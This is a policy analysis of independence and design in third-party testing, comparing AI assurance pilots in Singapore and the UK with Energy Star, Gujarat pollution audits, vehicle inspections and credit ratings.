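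The result may not carry over fully to the AI pilots. The fintech sandbox helped firms work towards legal authorisation to trade, which none of the AI pilots offers. The study also left out large companies such as Lloyds and HSBC, and such companies make up much of AI Live Testing. A bank doesn't need a regulator's sandbox to raise money. The Airlock's small companies are the closest match to the fintechs. If investors treat them the same way, the MHRA's announcement of the cohort will help them raise money, whatever the tests later show.

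### The Energy Star label

A sponsor has a conflict of interest when it promotes a programme and also decides which products are good enough for it. The US government had this conflict for years with Energy Star, its label for energy-efficient products, and an outside body eventually tested the programme by submitting fake products.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced the voluntary Energy Star label in 1992 and later ran it with the Department of Energy. By 2009 more than 40,000 models from over 2,400 manufacturers qualified for it, and the programme reported that it had saved consumers $19 billion in 2008. Manufacturers reported their own figures for most kinds of product.

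In June 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, began applying for the Energy Star label for products that did not exist. It invented four companies, with websites and rented mailboxes, and submitted 20 products. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that 15 were certified, two were rejected and three were still unanswered when the investigation ended. The certified products included an alarm clock that ran on petrol and was the size of a small generator. EPA officials thought it likely that nobody had read its description. Also certified was an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. The programme approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes, after asking for the details quickly so that it could list the monitor before the holiday season.

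Only four of the 20 products needed confirmation from an outside body. Officials rejected two of these because they insisted on proof from the designated tester and there was none. For the air cleaner, they accepted an e-mail from the invented company instead. They never gave an answer on the fourth, a string of lights. The programme certified 14 of the 16 products that needed no outside confirmation and rejected none of them.

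The numbers are small, but outside checks worked when officials actually made them. The test could not show how many real products fell short of their claims, because GAO gave its fake products figures that met the requirements. GAO also did not examine the checks on products already in shops, although earlier reports by the agencies' own inspectors had found those checks weak too.

It's less certain that the conflict of interest caused the failure. GAO blamed the lack of verification, not anyone's motives. The online form was meant to save administrative costs, and EPA officials said limited resources kept them from checking more products after sale. But a programme that measured its success in products listed and dollars saved had little to gain from turning applicants away. The EPA's inspector general had warned in 2007 that there was no evidence self-certification worked, and most of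 the system was still in place two years later.

The reform was substantial, and it began before GAO published. The EPA had issued a plan for independent testing in December 2009, six months into the undercover work. From January 2011, under the rules in EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products New Program Requirements*, manufacturers could no longer send new products to the agency for approval. Instead, an EPA-recognised laboratory had to test them, and then an EPA-recognised outside body had to certify them. The certifiers also had to re-test at least 10% of certified basic models later, alongside a separate government programme of tests. The EPA still requires outside certification, as EPA's *Third-Party Certification* explains.

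As an exception, manufacturers' own laboratories could still do the testing, even without accreditation, if they joined a scheme in which someone witnessed or supervised the work, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*. The reform separated promotion from approval but still allowed manufacturers to do some of the testing.

The AI pilots issue no label, so a sham applicant would gain less from getting into one, but it might still gain something. Two of GAO's invented companies received enquiries from real buyers because the programme listed them as partners.

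### Australia's age-checking trial

In Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial, both the government and the tester it hired had interests at stake, the government in the trial's outcome and the tester in the market for age assurance. Age assurance means checking or estimating someone's age, for example from an identity document or a photograph of their face.

The Australian government needed age-checking technology to work. A new law, due to take effect by 10 December 2025, set a minimum age of 16 for social media, and platforms could not enforce it without a way to tell which users were younger. The trial's main contractor was the Age Check Certification Scheme, which MLex's *Australia releases age-assurance trial findings as social media ban looms* (2025) describes as a UK-based certification body. As its name suggests, it certifies age-checking products. The trial covered more than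 60 technologies from 48 vendors.

The report appeared on 31 August 2025, a little over three months before the deadline. Its main finding, in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), was that age assurance can be done in Australia "privately, efficiently and effectively". The contractor found no substantial technological obstacle, but also no single solution that suits every setting. It described the industry as "dynamic, innovative and evolving" and its data handling as robust and secure. According to MLex, the report later warns that some data retention was unnecessary and that systems had trouble working together.

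The report declared itself neutral on policy, as Dundas Lawyers' *Federal Government releases report into age verification trials* (2025) notes, but the communications minister, Anika Wells, was not neutral about its findings. Biometric Update's *Australia releases Age Assurance Technology Trial final report* quotes her calling it the "latest piece of evidence" that platforms have the technology to protect young people.

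John Pane, chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, sat on the trial's advisory board until mid-August, when he resigned over the preliminary findings. *‘Big, red F’* (Sadler, 2025) reports that he called the final report a "sales pitch". The AVPA (2025), the trade association for companies that sell age checks, defended it as an independent evaluation at arm's length from government and regulators, with a formal statement of impartiality. That defence answers concerns about government influence but not about influence from the industry, which the AVPA represents.

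The Australian Department of Infrastructure also calls the contractor "an independent provider". That is fair under the ISO definition if the contractor neither sold nor used the products it tested. Under the accountants' standard, however, there is a self-interest threat. A law that makes platforms check ages should increase demand for certified age checks, so the contractor's business stood to benefit if the law went ahead smoothly. A finding that the technology wasn't ready could have put that benefit at risk. The threat would be greater if many of the 48 vendors were already the contractor's customers or might become customers later.

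This justifies examining the evidence closely, but not rejecting the findings. A body that certifies age checks is an obvious place to find people who know how to test them, and Pane's resignation shows that an adviser disagreed with the conclusions, but doesn't show that anyone changed a result. The headline finding that age checks "can be done" is also rather weak, because it could be true even if many children got past the checks and some adults were locked out. Whether the error rates are acceptable is a political question, which the minister's statement did not address.

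The trial was also more open than the AI pilots. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Publications* page has a register of conflicts of interest, minutes of the advisory board and at least one of the trial's datasets. Before the report was published, the trial's director said it would give every participant's score for technological readiness, according to Biometric Update's *AVPA laud findings from age assurance tech trial*. In Singapore, results stay between the deployer and the tester. Readers can therefore check far more of the Australian trial, even though its tester had a clearer commercial interest in the outcome than the sponsors in Singapore do.

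### The Airlock's evaluations

GAO answered to Congress, so the agencies that ran Energy Star could not control what it looked for. The AI Airlock's evaluators worked for the MHRA, which commissioned one evaluation of each completed phase.

For the pilot, it chose the University of Nottingham, where Professor Carl Macrae led the work. His team held 29 interview sessions with 25 people, ran three focus groups with MHRA staff, attended board and committee meetings, and read the programme's documents. They gave the MHRA feedback throughout, in an evaluation designed to be "constructive". The MHRA also lists the university among the organisations represented on the Airlock's governance groups. It is unclear whether this refers to the evaluators themselves, who sat in on meetings, or to a colleague with a say in the programme.

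Participants liked the programme but thought it was too short to explore their regulatory problems fully. Some found that the test plan took longer to write than they had expected. One person complained of workshops with "a lot of people" where not everyone contributed. The evaluators identified a tension between "critical independence and constructive guidance" in the MHRA's relations with the companies.

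Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated the second phase through interviews, observation and a survey. The MHRA's summary doesn't give the number of people who took part. Participants praised the programme's management and the trust it had created, but some found the workshops too theoretical, or dominated by those who knew most about regulation. Others wanted less paperwork, clearer terms, more technical AI expertise and more involvement of patients and clinicians. The Airlock's technical experts thought that testing needed six to 12 months. The most consistent complaint was that the discussions had not yet produced clear guidance or policy changes.

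The MHRA deserves some credit for changing evaluators between phases and publishing criticism in its own reports, and it seems to have listened to that criticism. In its *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), the first priority for phase three is to turn what it has learned into guidance. But the complaint about time, already raised in the pilot, came up again a year later.

Both evaluations were better suited to improving the Airlock than to deciding whether it was worth having. Woodnewton's objectives included working out how to scale up the programme and move it towards "business-as-usual", which assumes that it will continue. By the MHRA's account, neither evaluator repeated a test or submitted a difficult case to see how the programme would handle it. They mostly consulted participants, advisers and staff, with some patient views in the second phase. The MHRA reports that the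 pilot's application process "was seen as fair", but its list of interviewees includes none of the roughly 35 applicants who were turned down. Readers have only the MHRA's chapter on each evaluation, and the agency decided what to include.

Both times, the government agreed to fund the next phase before the MHRA had published its summary of the current phase's evaluation. The government confirmed a second phase on 17 March 2025, two weeks before the pilot was due to end. The MHRA published the pilot report on 16 October, the same day it introduced the second group of companies. On 8 April 2026 it announced three more years of funding "following a successful second phase", though the companies with virtual and real-world tests were only finishing their work in April and May. The summary of Woodnewton's findings came out in June.

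Officials may well have seen earlier versions, and the hurry has an innocent explanation. A programme on annual budgets has to secure next year's money before this year's results are in, or lose its staff. Longer funding could also fix the problem that participants in the pilot complained about most, since the MHRA says it will allow longer tests. But the MHRA had a direct financial interest when it judged the second phase a success, and the public had no independent assessment of that phase to compare with the MHRA's.

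## Who pays the tester, and how payment changes findings

The MHRA chose the evaluators of the AI Airlock. Companies that need an outside check on a product or a set of accounts usually choose their tester too, and they pay its fee. Critics have long argued that this arrangement biases the result. A tester that reports a serious fault risks losing that company's future business, and perhaps the business of others who hear about it. Outsiders seldom catch a false report, because hardly anyone repeats the test. The tester therefore has more to gain from a favourable report than from an accurate one, so reports will tend to be favourable.

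Suppose a tester finds a serious fault in a bank's chatbot. In this invented example, the tester expects to lose £50,000 of business if it reports the fault, and £500,000 from damage to its reputation if it hides the fault and someone finds out. Hiding the fault is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 10%. At 5%, hiding it costs an average of £25,000, half as much as reporting it. At 20%, the average rises to £100,000, twice as much as reporting it.

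A reform could change any of these numbers. The £50,000 would shrink if someone other than the bank chose and paid the tester, and the chance of exposure would rise if a second tester repeated some of the tests. A heavier penalty would also help, but with a 5% chance of exposure it would have to exceed £1 million.

Many testers would report the fault whatever the consequences for them, and few of the others would make this calculation consciously. But a tester can be biased without deciding to lie. AI testing involves a lot of judgement, for example about whether an answer is harmful or how many bad answers amount to a problem. A tester can repeatedly give its client the benefit of the doubt without writing anything it knows to be false. Such leniency is also harder to expose than an invented number.

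### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how payment changes findings comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to send the regulator a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases.

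The scheme's rules included several safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate from the regulator every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid 24,000 rupees on average (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the readings.

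Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that they judged eligible for these audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Most were textile factories. A random draw put 233 of them into a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

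- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers called these repeat visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

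Checking even 20% of readings can deter falsification, because an audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had an independent one-in-five chance of a back-check, a team that falsified its readings at all 15 would avoid a back-check entirely only about 4% of the time.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with the colleges' findings under both systems.

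In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles from their boilers, and 73% of all their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks put only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. They also found more plants with very low pollution than the auditors had. Duflo and colleagues conclude that the auditors were making up data, since writing down a figure just under the limit is cheaper than taking a sample.

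| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors joining the reformed system cannot easily explain the change, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once in the second year, and those same firms reported higher pollution under the reformed one. The auditors reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, whatever ties they had to clients, although Duflo and colleagues also discuss a theory from psychology that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

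Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visit. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary.) Most of the drop was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limits barely changed. A few extremely high readings in the comparison group enlarged the estimate, and capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers think those readings were genuine. With or without the cap, more honest testing seems to have led to cleaner plants, an effect that most studies of auditing cannot show.

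The trial can't show which part of the reform produced the results, because the researchers introduced all the parts together. They offer two clues from non-randomised comparisons. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. Auditors in the ordinary system also reported more accurately after a recent surprise visit to a client plant, which suggests that the checks had an effect of their own.

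Duflo and colleagues expect the parts of the Gujarat reform to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would benefit from a reputation for leniency even with back-checks. Without back-checks, a plant could undo the effect of central payment by bribing its auditor. The trial did not test central payment alone, so it does not prove that a government should pay the testers.

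The result also applies only partly to AI. Pollution is a physical quantity with a legal limit and standard instruments, whereas an AI tester often has to decide what to measure, and two honest testers can reach different conclusions about the same chatbot. The plants also had an unusually strong reason to want false reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the trial.

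### Competition among testers

Competition seems to have encouraged leniency in vehicle testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State. Most of the facilities also repair cars, so a satisfied customer can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Where the government fixes the price of the test, a garage can compete by passing more cars but not by charging less.

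Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Each extra competitor mattered less than the one before, but the effect continued up to the sixth. New garages were the most likely to respond to competition by being lenient, because they had few regular customers and poor odds of survival. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave were less likely to do this.

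Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so areas with more garages might simply have had cleaner cars. Bennett and colleagues consider this very unlikely. Competition had more effect on cars whose results were easier to manipulate, and it's hard to see why cleaner cars would produce that pattern.

In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied what happened when a state tightened its vehicle emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed, which suggests how much discretion inspectors had.

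Singapore and the UK both hope to see more AI testing firms, but nearly all of these firms will be new and short of regular customers. The most lenient garages in New York were too, so the new testers may also be lenient. Testers compete to give their customers what they want, so the effect of competition depends on what that is. A driver wants a pass certificate, while a hospital that plans to rely on an AI tool mostly wants to know whether it works. More competition should help the hospital but could hurt people who rely on a certificate that someone else paid for.

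### Credit ratings and the choice of payer

If payment by the tested company causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to charge the people who use the results. Credit rating agencies use both models. A company that borrows by selling bonds usually pays an agency such as S&P to rate how likely it is to repay. Egan-Jones, a smaller agency, charges investors instead.

*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared corporate bond ratings from Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with those from three agencies that issuers pay. Egan-Jones was not consistently stricter than the other three, so who paid did not by itself determine how strict the ratings were. Of those three, S&P was both stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often, which is useful to investors.

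The comparison includes only one investor-paid agency, so it cannot separate the effect of payment from that of Egan-Jones's staff, data and methods. Other researchers have the same difficulty. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* counts a company as overrated if S&P rates it more favourably than Egan-Jones does, but acknowledges that the two agencies may disagree simply because they use different models.

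Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia, who compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which a difference in the agencies' models would not obviously explain. Duflo and colleagues also cite Griffin and Tang's study of a single agency, where an internal team that monitored ratings of complex debt products was more accurate than the more business-minded team that assigned them. The payment argument therefore still has some support in credit ratings, but the effect seems much weaker than in Gujarat.

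Investors also have their own interests. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors have to hold more capital against a bond with a poor rating, so an investor who wants the high yield may also want a flattering rating. Changing who pays a tester does not make it neutral, because the new payer may also want a particular result.

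### When reputation keeps testers honest

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that testers depend on their reputations. They argue that nobody who cares about the truth will pay a firm known for selling favourable reports, and that a firm with many clients risks losing them all by lying for one. The critics' case, as *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) presents it, allows for this reply. Critics argue that payment by issuers distorts ratings to the extent that fear of losing reputation, or of regulatory penalties, fails to deter the agencies.

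Reputation did little to encourage accurate audits in Gujarat's ordinary system. The regulator believed that the audits were useless for enforcement and gave them only a cursory review, so it was unlikely to learn which auditors were accurate. The plants hired the auditors, so an auditor could profit from being known among them as lenient. New York's garages could also profit from a reputation for leniency, since their customers were the drivers and not the people breathing the fumes.

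Ratings paid for by the rated company can improve when a rival makes errors visible. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality...*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, began to cover it. Afterwards, S&P's ratings responded more to credit risk and its rating changes carried more information. Egan-Jones did not choose companies at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. But a plausible explanation is that investors could now compare the two ratings, and S&P stood to lose credibility if its own looked out of date.

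A new competitor does not always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third bond-rating agency entered the market. Those agencies were competing for issuers' fees. Egan-Jones competed with S&P for investors' trust but not for issuers' fees.

Concern for its reputation should keep a tester honest when the people who rely on its reports can later find out whether they were right, and when those people influence who gets hired next. Bond ratings largely meet the first condition because both defaults and the ratings that preceded them are public. AI testing currently falls well short of it. When a chatbot gives a customer wrong advice, often only the customer and the deployer know. The deployer may also have changed the system since the test, so the tester can reasonably say that it tested something different.

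### Payment in Singapore's programme

Singapore's sponsors do not charge for their guidance or introductions, and they do not pay testers directly. IMDA warns that testers who have worked for free may now want paid business, which implies that at least some testing so far has been unpaid. IMDA says that after the introductions, the deployer picks its partner on the basis of "commercial discussions". The deployer thus chooses the tester and negotiates any fee, as the plants did in Gujarat's ordinary system.

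In July 2025 IMDA was working towards a partial subsidy, but it is unclear whether the subsidy began. In August 2026 the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Sandbox* page still offered deployers "limited funding to access specialist expertise", but did not state an amount or name any recipients. The sponsors do not appear to have announced any payments.

Even if payments have begun, the subsidy would do little for independence. It goes to the deployer, which would still choose the tester and decide whether to rehire it. In the worked example, the tester would still stand to lose its £50,000. The subsidy would make testing cheaper, which may matter more to the sponsors, since cost keeps some deployers from testing at all. The preference for tests done in Singapore would help the local testing industry but would not affect accuracy.

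Price may be a useful clue here, as it was in Gujarat. If a tester later offers a test like the pilot's for much less than the cost of its staff's time, a customer should ask what the tester plans to leave out. A free test in a pilot is harder to interpret, because the firm may be doing thorough work at a loss to win customers.

Singapore's programme therefore has most of the features of the payment problem. The deployer picks the tester, the tester hopes for more work, and the results are confidential, so outsiders have almost no chance of exposing a false report. But the pressure to mislead is probably much weaker than it was in Gujarat, where a plant with a bad report risked closure, because a deployer in Singapore can keep a bad report private and fix the fault.

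Deployers are also the main readers of these results. Most of those in the pilot planned to use the application themselves, so they had more reason to want its faults reported. Five of the 17 had built theirs for business clients, and had more reason to want faults left out of a report those clients might see. Even in the first group, a manager who has promised to launch a product by a certain date may want a more favourable report than the organisation as a whole does.

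The pressure will grow if the results begin to matter to outsiders. A government buyer might require an outside test before signing a contract, or an insurer might offer a discount for one. Deployers would then have the same reason to look for a lenient tester as a driver with an old car that needs to pass inspection. Deployers and testers mostly seem to have worked well together in the pilot, but that is little evidence of how they would behave if more depended on the results.

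### Payment in the British programmes

In AI Live Testing, the regulator, the FCA, pays the tester. Its contract notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), shows that it hired Advai for nine months from September 2025 for £280,560 before tax. In May 2026 the FCA used an option to extend the contract by three months, to 18 September, at the same monthly rate, raising its value to £374,080. That is about £25,000 for each of the 15 places in the two cohorts, though Advai also has other duties under the contract.

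Advai won the work in an open competition among fourteen bidders. The FCA gave 70% of the marks for technical quality and 30% for cost, and it pays Advai monthly in arrears. Both notices record that the FCA prepared a conflicts of interest assessment, but it did not publish the assessment. The second cohort is due to finish by the end of 2026, after the extended contract ends, although the procurement record allows for an extension to late January 2027.

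The FCA has not announced a fee for the firms that take part. Its *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) reports that firms and other respondents had complained about the cost of validating each AI model, so free specialist help is worth having. The FCA funds its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, so the industry as a whole indirectly pays for Advai's work, and no single bank can withhold the money if it dislikes what Advai finds.

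This resembles Gujarat's central fund and is clearly a better payment arrangement than Singapore's. But Advai still has to satisfy the FCA if it wants more work under the programme, and the contract's stated purpose is "to enable the safe and responsible adoption of AI" in financial services. Advai also contributes to publications about Live Testing, so it can help shape the public account of a programme that pays it. The payment notices mention neither back-checks nor pay for accuracy, both of which Gujarat used.

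Advai has had other work from the FCA. In June and July 2025 the FCA paid it £100,000 for "discovery work and options to build testing and evaluation regimes" (FCA, 2025). The tender for Live Testing came out on 8 July, six days before that contract ended. The contract notice does not link the two, and a firm that has just done similar work may be the best candidate. Stotles' *Project Libra*, a listing on a procurement website, describes a further contract worth £447,620 for Advai to test a system that the FCA is building for itself.

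If that listing is right, the three contracts add up to roughly £900,000, which would be a lot of money for a small or medium-sized company, as the FCA classes Advai. This gives Advai a stronger financial reason to stay on good terms with the FCA than with any one bank in the programme, though nothing here suggests that it has softened a finding. Advai should therefore find it easier to criticise a bank's system than the FCA's programme. In its announcement of the first cohort, the FCA describes Advai as a provider of "independent technical evidence", which is best read as independent of the firms but not of the regulator.

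The AI Airlock's basic design doesn't include an outside tester, so the question of who pays one doesn't arise. The health department funds the programme, but manufacturers in the pilot bore part of the cost of testing their own products by supplying data and test environments. This is more acceptable than it sounds because they do not draw up the test plan alone. The American and Spanish programmes also have no outside tester paid by the company.

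The UK also has an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, which DSIT announced in September 2025. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) describes it as support for research, pilot projects, prototypes and new methods, mainly for testing highly capable AI systems. The entry, last updated in late July 2026, names no recipients, and DSIT does not appear to have published a list of awards. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell whether the money is going to universities, to firms that sell testing, or to companies that want their own systems tested.

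Grants create different incentives depending on who receives them. A university that receives money to invent a new test has little reason to care whether a particular bank's chatbot passes it. A testing firm with the same grant has a product to sell, and will want the project to show that its method works. A deployer that receives money to hire a tester can still choose whom to hire, as it could under Singapore's proposed subsidy. DSIT could clear up much of the uncertainty about these incentives by publishing each award with the recipient's name, the amount and any commercial interest the recipient has in the method.

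## Who chooses what is tested

A tester with no financial reason to please anyone will still produce a reassuring report if someone else has set an easy test. Several choices in a test's design can each determine the outcome in advance, including which systems to examine, which risks to look for, how to measure them, what inputs to use, how many to run, and what result counts as good enough.

Suppose a bank's chatbot answers most questions well but misleads customers who write in poor English. A tester's report could be accurate and still not reveal this fault. The bank could enter a different chatbot, or ask the tester to look only for offensive language or to score answers for politeness. It could also supply questions from its own help pages, which are in perfect English. Even with suitable questions, a test of 20 might miss the fault. And if only one customer in 20 writes in poor English,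 the chatbot could mislead all of them and still score above a 90% pass mark.

The three main programmes divide these choices differently.

| Choice | Singapore's pilot | AI Airlock | AI Live Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Deployers volunteer, within the sponsors' ground rules | MHRA selects from applicants | FCA panel selects from applicants |
| Risks | Deployer | MHRA picks the regulatory question, then agrees a test plan with the company | Firm proposes, then discusses with the FCA and Advai |
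| Metrics | Deployer and tester | Company and MHRA | Firm, with the FCA and Advai reviewing its approach |
| Test data | Deployer's records, or data the tester creates | Company | Use by the firm's real customers |
| Number of tests | Whatever the time allows | Varies with the test plan | Depends on when there is enough monitoring data |
| Pass mark | Deployer and tester | None for the product as a whole | No general pass mark |

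### Which systems enter

All three programmes rely on volunteers, so a company that expects an embarrassing result can stay away. The British sponsors then choose among the volunteers and favour well-prepared companies. The Airlock's pilot accepted only products that were ready for testing, and the MHRA reports that the evaluators found the chosen companies already well advanced in their thinking. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* requires applicants to have already identified their system's risks, to have done some testing and to be able to show how they would test the system in live use. The system should also have the potential to contribute to UK economic growth.

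These rules are sensible for programmes with few places, but they make a low failure rate among participants weak evidence about the AI that other banks and hospitals use. A place in Live Testing also covers one use of AI, not the whole firm, so a bank with ten systems can enter the one it trusts most. Selection isn't entirely biased towards reliable systems, because the MHRA also looks for products that present a regulatory challenge, and these may be harder than average to get right.

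### Which risks to look for

In Singapore's pilot, each deployer listed the risks that mattered most to it, and the tests covered some of them. The AI Verify Foundation reports that testers checked 15 of the 17 applications for inaccuracy, nine for unsafe content, and nine for breaches of the rules that applied to their use. They checked five for reputational risk, five for unfair bias, three for security risks, three for inappropriate disclosure of data, and one for lack of transparency towards users.

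The same chart shows 15 risks that a deployer rated as high priority but nobody tested during the pilot, compared with the 50 that testers covered. Each type of risk accounted for between one and three of the 15. Security therefore went untested in at least a quarter, and possibly half, of the applications whose deployers gave it high priority. For inaccuracy, the share was at most about one in eight.

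Dropped tests explain only part of the difference, though. At most six of the 17 deployers gave security a high priority to begin with, possibly because twelve of the applications served only an organisation's own staff. There may also have been more hostile testing than the figures show, since seven applications went through red-teaming, some of it aimed at unsafe content.

Deployers drew up their lists of risks to test in two ways. Some, such as Standard Chartered with its tester PwC, began by rating each risk on a long published list of AI risks. Others began with their own and their users' concerns. The foundation says the second approach is often faster but may need follow-up to justify the decisions. This approach also leaves less of a record, because deployers don't have to explain why they left out risks they never considered. The foundation's two examples of it, the Fourtitude and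 Changi Airport chatbots, both serve the public, who had the most reason to want such a record.

The MHRA kept more of the choice for itself. Applicants to the Airlock's pilot most often asked whether their product counted as a medical device, and three of the four companies that finished the pilot had wanted to explore that question. The Airlock team left it out because time was short, other regulatory bodies were looking into it, and the team preferred questions that nobody had explored. The question came up again in the second phase, when the MHRA chose seven companies to fit three areas that the pilot had left unresolved.

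Within the chosen area, MHRA staff worked with the company on a test plan that set out the hypotheses, methods, timetable and likely risks. This gave the regulator a say in the testing that Singapore's sponsors never had. But a plan built around a regulatory question can miss the product's most important risk, as happened in the Philips project. Philips's product drafts the summary at the end of a radiologist's report. The project examined how to judge such text, but the time available and the volume of data prevented it from assessing the product's clinical accuracy. The MHRA acknowledges that the potential for harmful errors "remains insufficiently explored".

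AI Live Testing starts from the firm's own list of risks. In the first stage, the firm, the FCA and Advai discuss the system and identify its main risks. The second stage is a review of the firm's testing and monitoring plans, mostly of how well they address those risks. The firm then runs the live test itself by monitoring the system in use, and the parties evaluate the findings together. So although the FCA hired Advai for its testing expertise, Advai's role is closer to a reviewer's than to Softserve's at Changi General Hospital.

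If a firm leaves out a risk, specialists at both the FCA and Advai have a chance to catch it, which is a better check than Singapore's pilot had. But the firm still collects the data, and the FCA says only that it "may" ask to see monitoring information.

### How to measure a risk

Two testers can agree on which risk to test but get opposite results because they measure it differently. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure of whether an application sticks to its source documents. One version checks that the source supports the answer, and another checks only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the source says a clinic opens on weekdays and a chatbot tells a patient it opens at nine on weekdays, the answer fails the first version and passes the second.

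An average score can also hide an error in the fact that matters most. Some measures of summary quality weight every claim equally, so a summary of a colonoscopy report could score 90% with nine of its ten facts right and the number of polyps wrong.

The Airlock's test of SmartGuideline, AutoMedica's tool for looking up clinical guidelines, shows how much the choice of metric can matter. The main safety measure was the rate of invented answers. An early version of the tool invented nothing in 413 tests, while ChatGPT-4o, the general-purpose model that AutoMedica chose for comparison, gave invented answers in six of 80. But SmartGuideline failed to answer 35 of its 413 questions, while ChatGPT-4o answered all 80. If the measure had been the share of questions answered without inventing anything, the two would have been almost level, at 91.5% for SmartGuideline and 92.5% for ChatGPT-4o.

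AutoMedica then improved the tool, and the later version failed to answer only five of 436 questions, so SmartGuideline's advantage in that test doesn't depend on the metric. The advantage may still depend on what the tool was compared with, because the project had no time to compare it with doctors looking up the guidelines in the usual way. A hospital considering buying the tool would want that comparison. The risk scoring also treated unanswered questions as harmless, on the grounds that a doctor can't act on missing information. This seems right when the doctor has time to look elsewhere, but less so in an emergency.

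In Singapore, testers used an LLM to score the answers in most of the 17 applications, usually with people checking a sample. This saves a lot of work, but the scoring model's biases affect the results. In the Philips project, the LLM judge gave higher marks to summaries that included recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were appropriate. Two radiologists reviewed its scores for completeness and disagreed with 49 out of 140. A company that knew about the bias toward recommendations could raise its score by adding them.

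### Where the test data come from

Finding or making suitable test data was the most common practical problem in the Singapore pilot, affecting 13 of the 17 applications. Some solutions made the test easier. For a road-safety chatbot, the tester Verify AI had an LLM write questions from the same document that the chatbot consults. These questions check whether the chatbot can find what is in the document, but are less likely to show how it responds when a driver asks about something else.

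SmartGuideline had a similar advantage. The doctors who tested it worked from questions based on national clinical guidelines and the British National Formulary, a reference book on medicines, and the tool looks up its answers in those same sources. Small changes in wording could still stop it from answering. It could list the signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needed a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria".

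Test data can also be too adversarial to represent ordinary use. Tortus AI, which makes a note-taker for medical consultations, tested a safeguard against users who try to manipulate the tool. The MHRA reports that the safeguard worked well in virtual tests but made no significant difference in live use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. It also reports that material outside the tool's intended purpose appeared in about 39% of real-world notes without active safeguards and 20% with them. That drop is hard to reconcile with the first finding unless the figures also cover other safeguards.

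The Airlock's team never saw the data that companies used in the pilot's tests. The MHRA says it therefore could not verify whether the data met the legal definition of appropriate clinical data. The team also did not review the technical files, in which a manufacturer documents how its device meets the requirements. Several of these files did not exist yet because the products were at an early stage. The MHRA considered this appropriate because the programme's purpose was to find problems with the rules, not to assess whether products complied with them.

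That defence is fair for the products, but weaker when the MHRA draws general lessons from the results. The pilot's report recommends that guidance should encourage look-up techniques like SmartGuideline's, given their "demonstrated ability to reduce hallucinations". The demonstration was AutoMedica's test of its own product, on data that the MHRA had not seen. The test had strengths, including that the doctors didn't know which of the two systems they were using. But a regulator should probably look at a test's questions before basing guidance on it.

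The MHRA identified a problem with the data in the Philips project. Philips based its tests on a public database of American hospital records, and the MHRA says the LLM in the tests had also been trained on that database. Good practice is to keep training and test data strictly apart, because a model may do better on data it was trained on.

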